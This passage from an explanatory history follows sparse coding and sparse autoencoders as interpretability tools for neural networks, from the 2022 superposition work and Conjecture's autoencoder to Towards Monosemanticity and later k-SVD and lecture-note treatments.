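| Word senses | After September 2022 | Corrected the history and showed that sparse coding had worked on embeddings |
| Vector symbolic architectures | After September 2022 | Served as a comparison |
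| Frames | After September 2022 | Gave another description of the triangles |

All the ideas in the table that contributed to the mathematics were already included in September 2022. Of the later additions, the word-sense research was the most relevant in practice, because it used the method that interpretability researchers were about to adopt.

### Sparse coding becomes a standard tool

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues described finding features in a trained network as a matrix problem. Given a matrix H of activations, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, the goal is to find a sparse matrix A and a matrix of directions B whose product is approximately H. Arora and colleagues had solved this problem with k-SVD for the case where the rows of H are word vectors.

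The team expected it to be much harder for a large language model. H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, and there could be a thousand times more features than neurons. Nobody would know how many features to look for. Training would not help either, because the network would already have as much superposition as was useful for its performance.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, researchers at the AI company Conjecture, tried a simpler method in December 2022. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector h and computes a list of feature strengths f, which it uses to reconstruct h:

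f = ReLU(W_e h + b)

h′ = W_d f

Loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ Σ f_i

The columns of W_d are the feature directions. The last term is an L1 penalty that encourages the autoencoder to use few features. Sparse coding with k-SVD has to search for the coefficients of each new vector, while an autoencoder computes them in one step. This makes the autoencoder easier to use on very large datasets, but less powerful at recovering features.

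An autoencoder can't recover information the network has already lost, such as the separate strengths of two antipodal features that are active together. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If λ is 0.2 and each feature direction has length 1, the loss for a single feature of strength 1 is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a strength of 0.9.

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported that their autoencoder, tested on sparse combinations of artificial features, learned features almost identical to the true ones. They also explored three ways to estimate the number of features, all of which looked promising on the artificial data: counting the autoencoder's unused units, examining its loss, and comparing the features learned by autoencoders of different sizes. Early results on a small language model were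 inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or hadn't trained for long enough.

The artificial test was a necessary check, since the researchers knew the right answer. But they had built the data from sparse sums of directions, which is the structure the method assumes, so the test couldn't show whether a language model's activations have that structure.

In 2023, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* compared learned directions in language-model activations with individual neurons, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The learned directions received the highest automatic interpretability scores, which were based on correlations calculated from ten text fragments per feature. The fragments included random ones as well as those that activated the feature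 most strongly, which avoids part of the problem with the SoLU ratings.

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* the same year. They used a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found that its features were more monosemantic than the neurons. Two of the paper's authors had direct links to the older work. Bricken was one of the two people thanked for pointing out the missing references, and Adly Templeton, the second author, had written the 2020 thesis on word vectors. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, members of the team recall that they first tried very simple networks that classify handwritten digits, because they expected these to be easier than language models.

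The older algorithm, k-SVD, is still useful alongside autoencoders. *Finding Monosemantic Subspaces and Human-Compatible Interpretations in Vision Transformers through Sparse Coding* (2025) describes a faster version and applies it to vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, where it significantly outperformed a sparse autoencoder. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab cautioned that extending dictionary learning to new fields requires enough data and sufficiently high-dimensional vectors. The quality of the result also depends on how little the directions overlap, much as in compressed sensing.

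By 2026, the method was ordinary course material. *Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a set of lecture notes, writes an activation vector as a constant plus a sum of a few atoms with nonnegative weights. This is the 2016 formula for word vectors, including the term "atoms", except for the constant and the restriction on the weights.

Researchers still disagree about how much the learned atoms reveal. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found in their text-embedding study that autoencoders of different sizes shared many features, which extends the check Arora and colleagues made by rerunning k-SVD. But the 2026 study of subject-verb agreement found that circuits of individual neurons could be about as small as circuits of autoencoder features.
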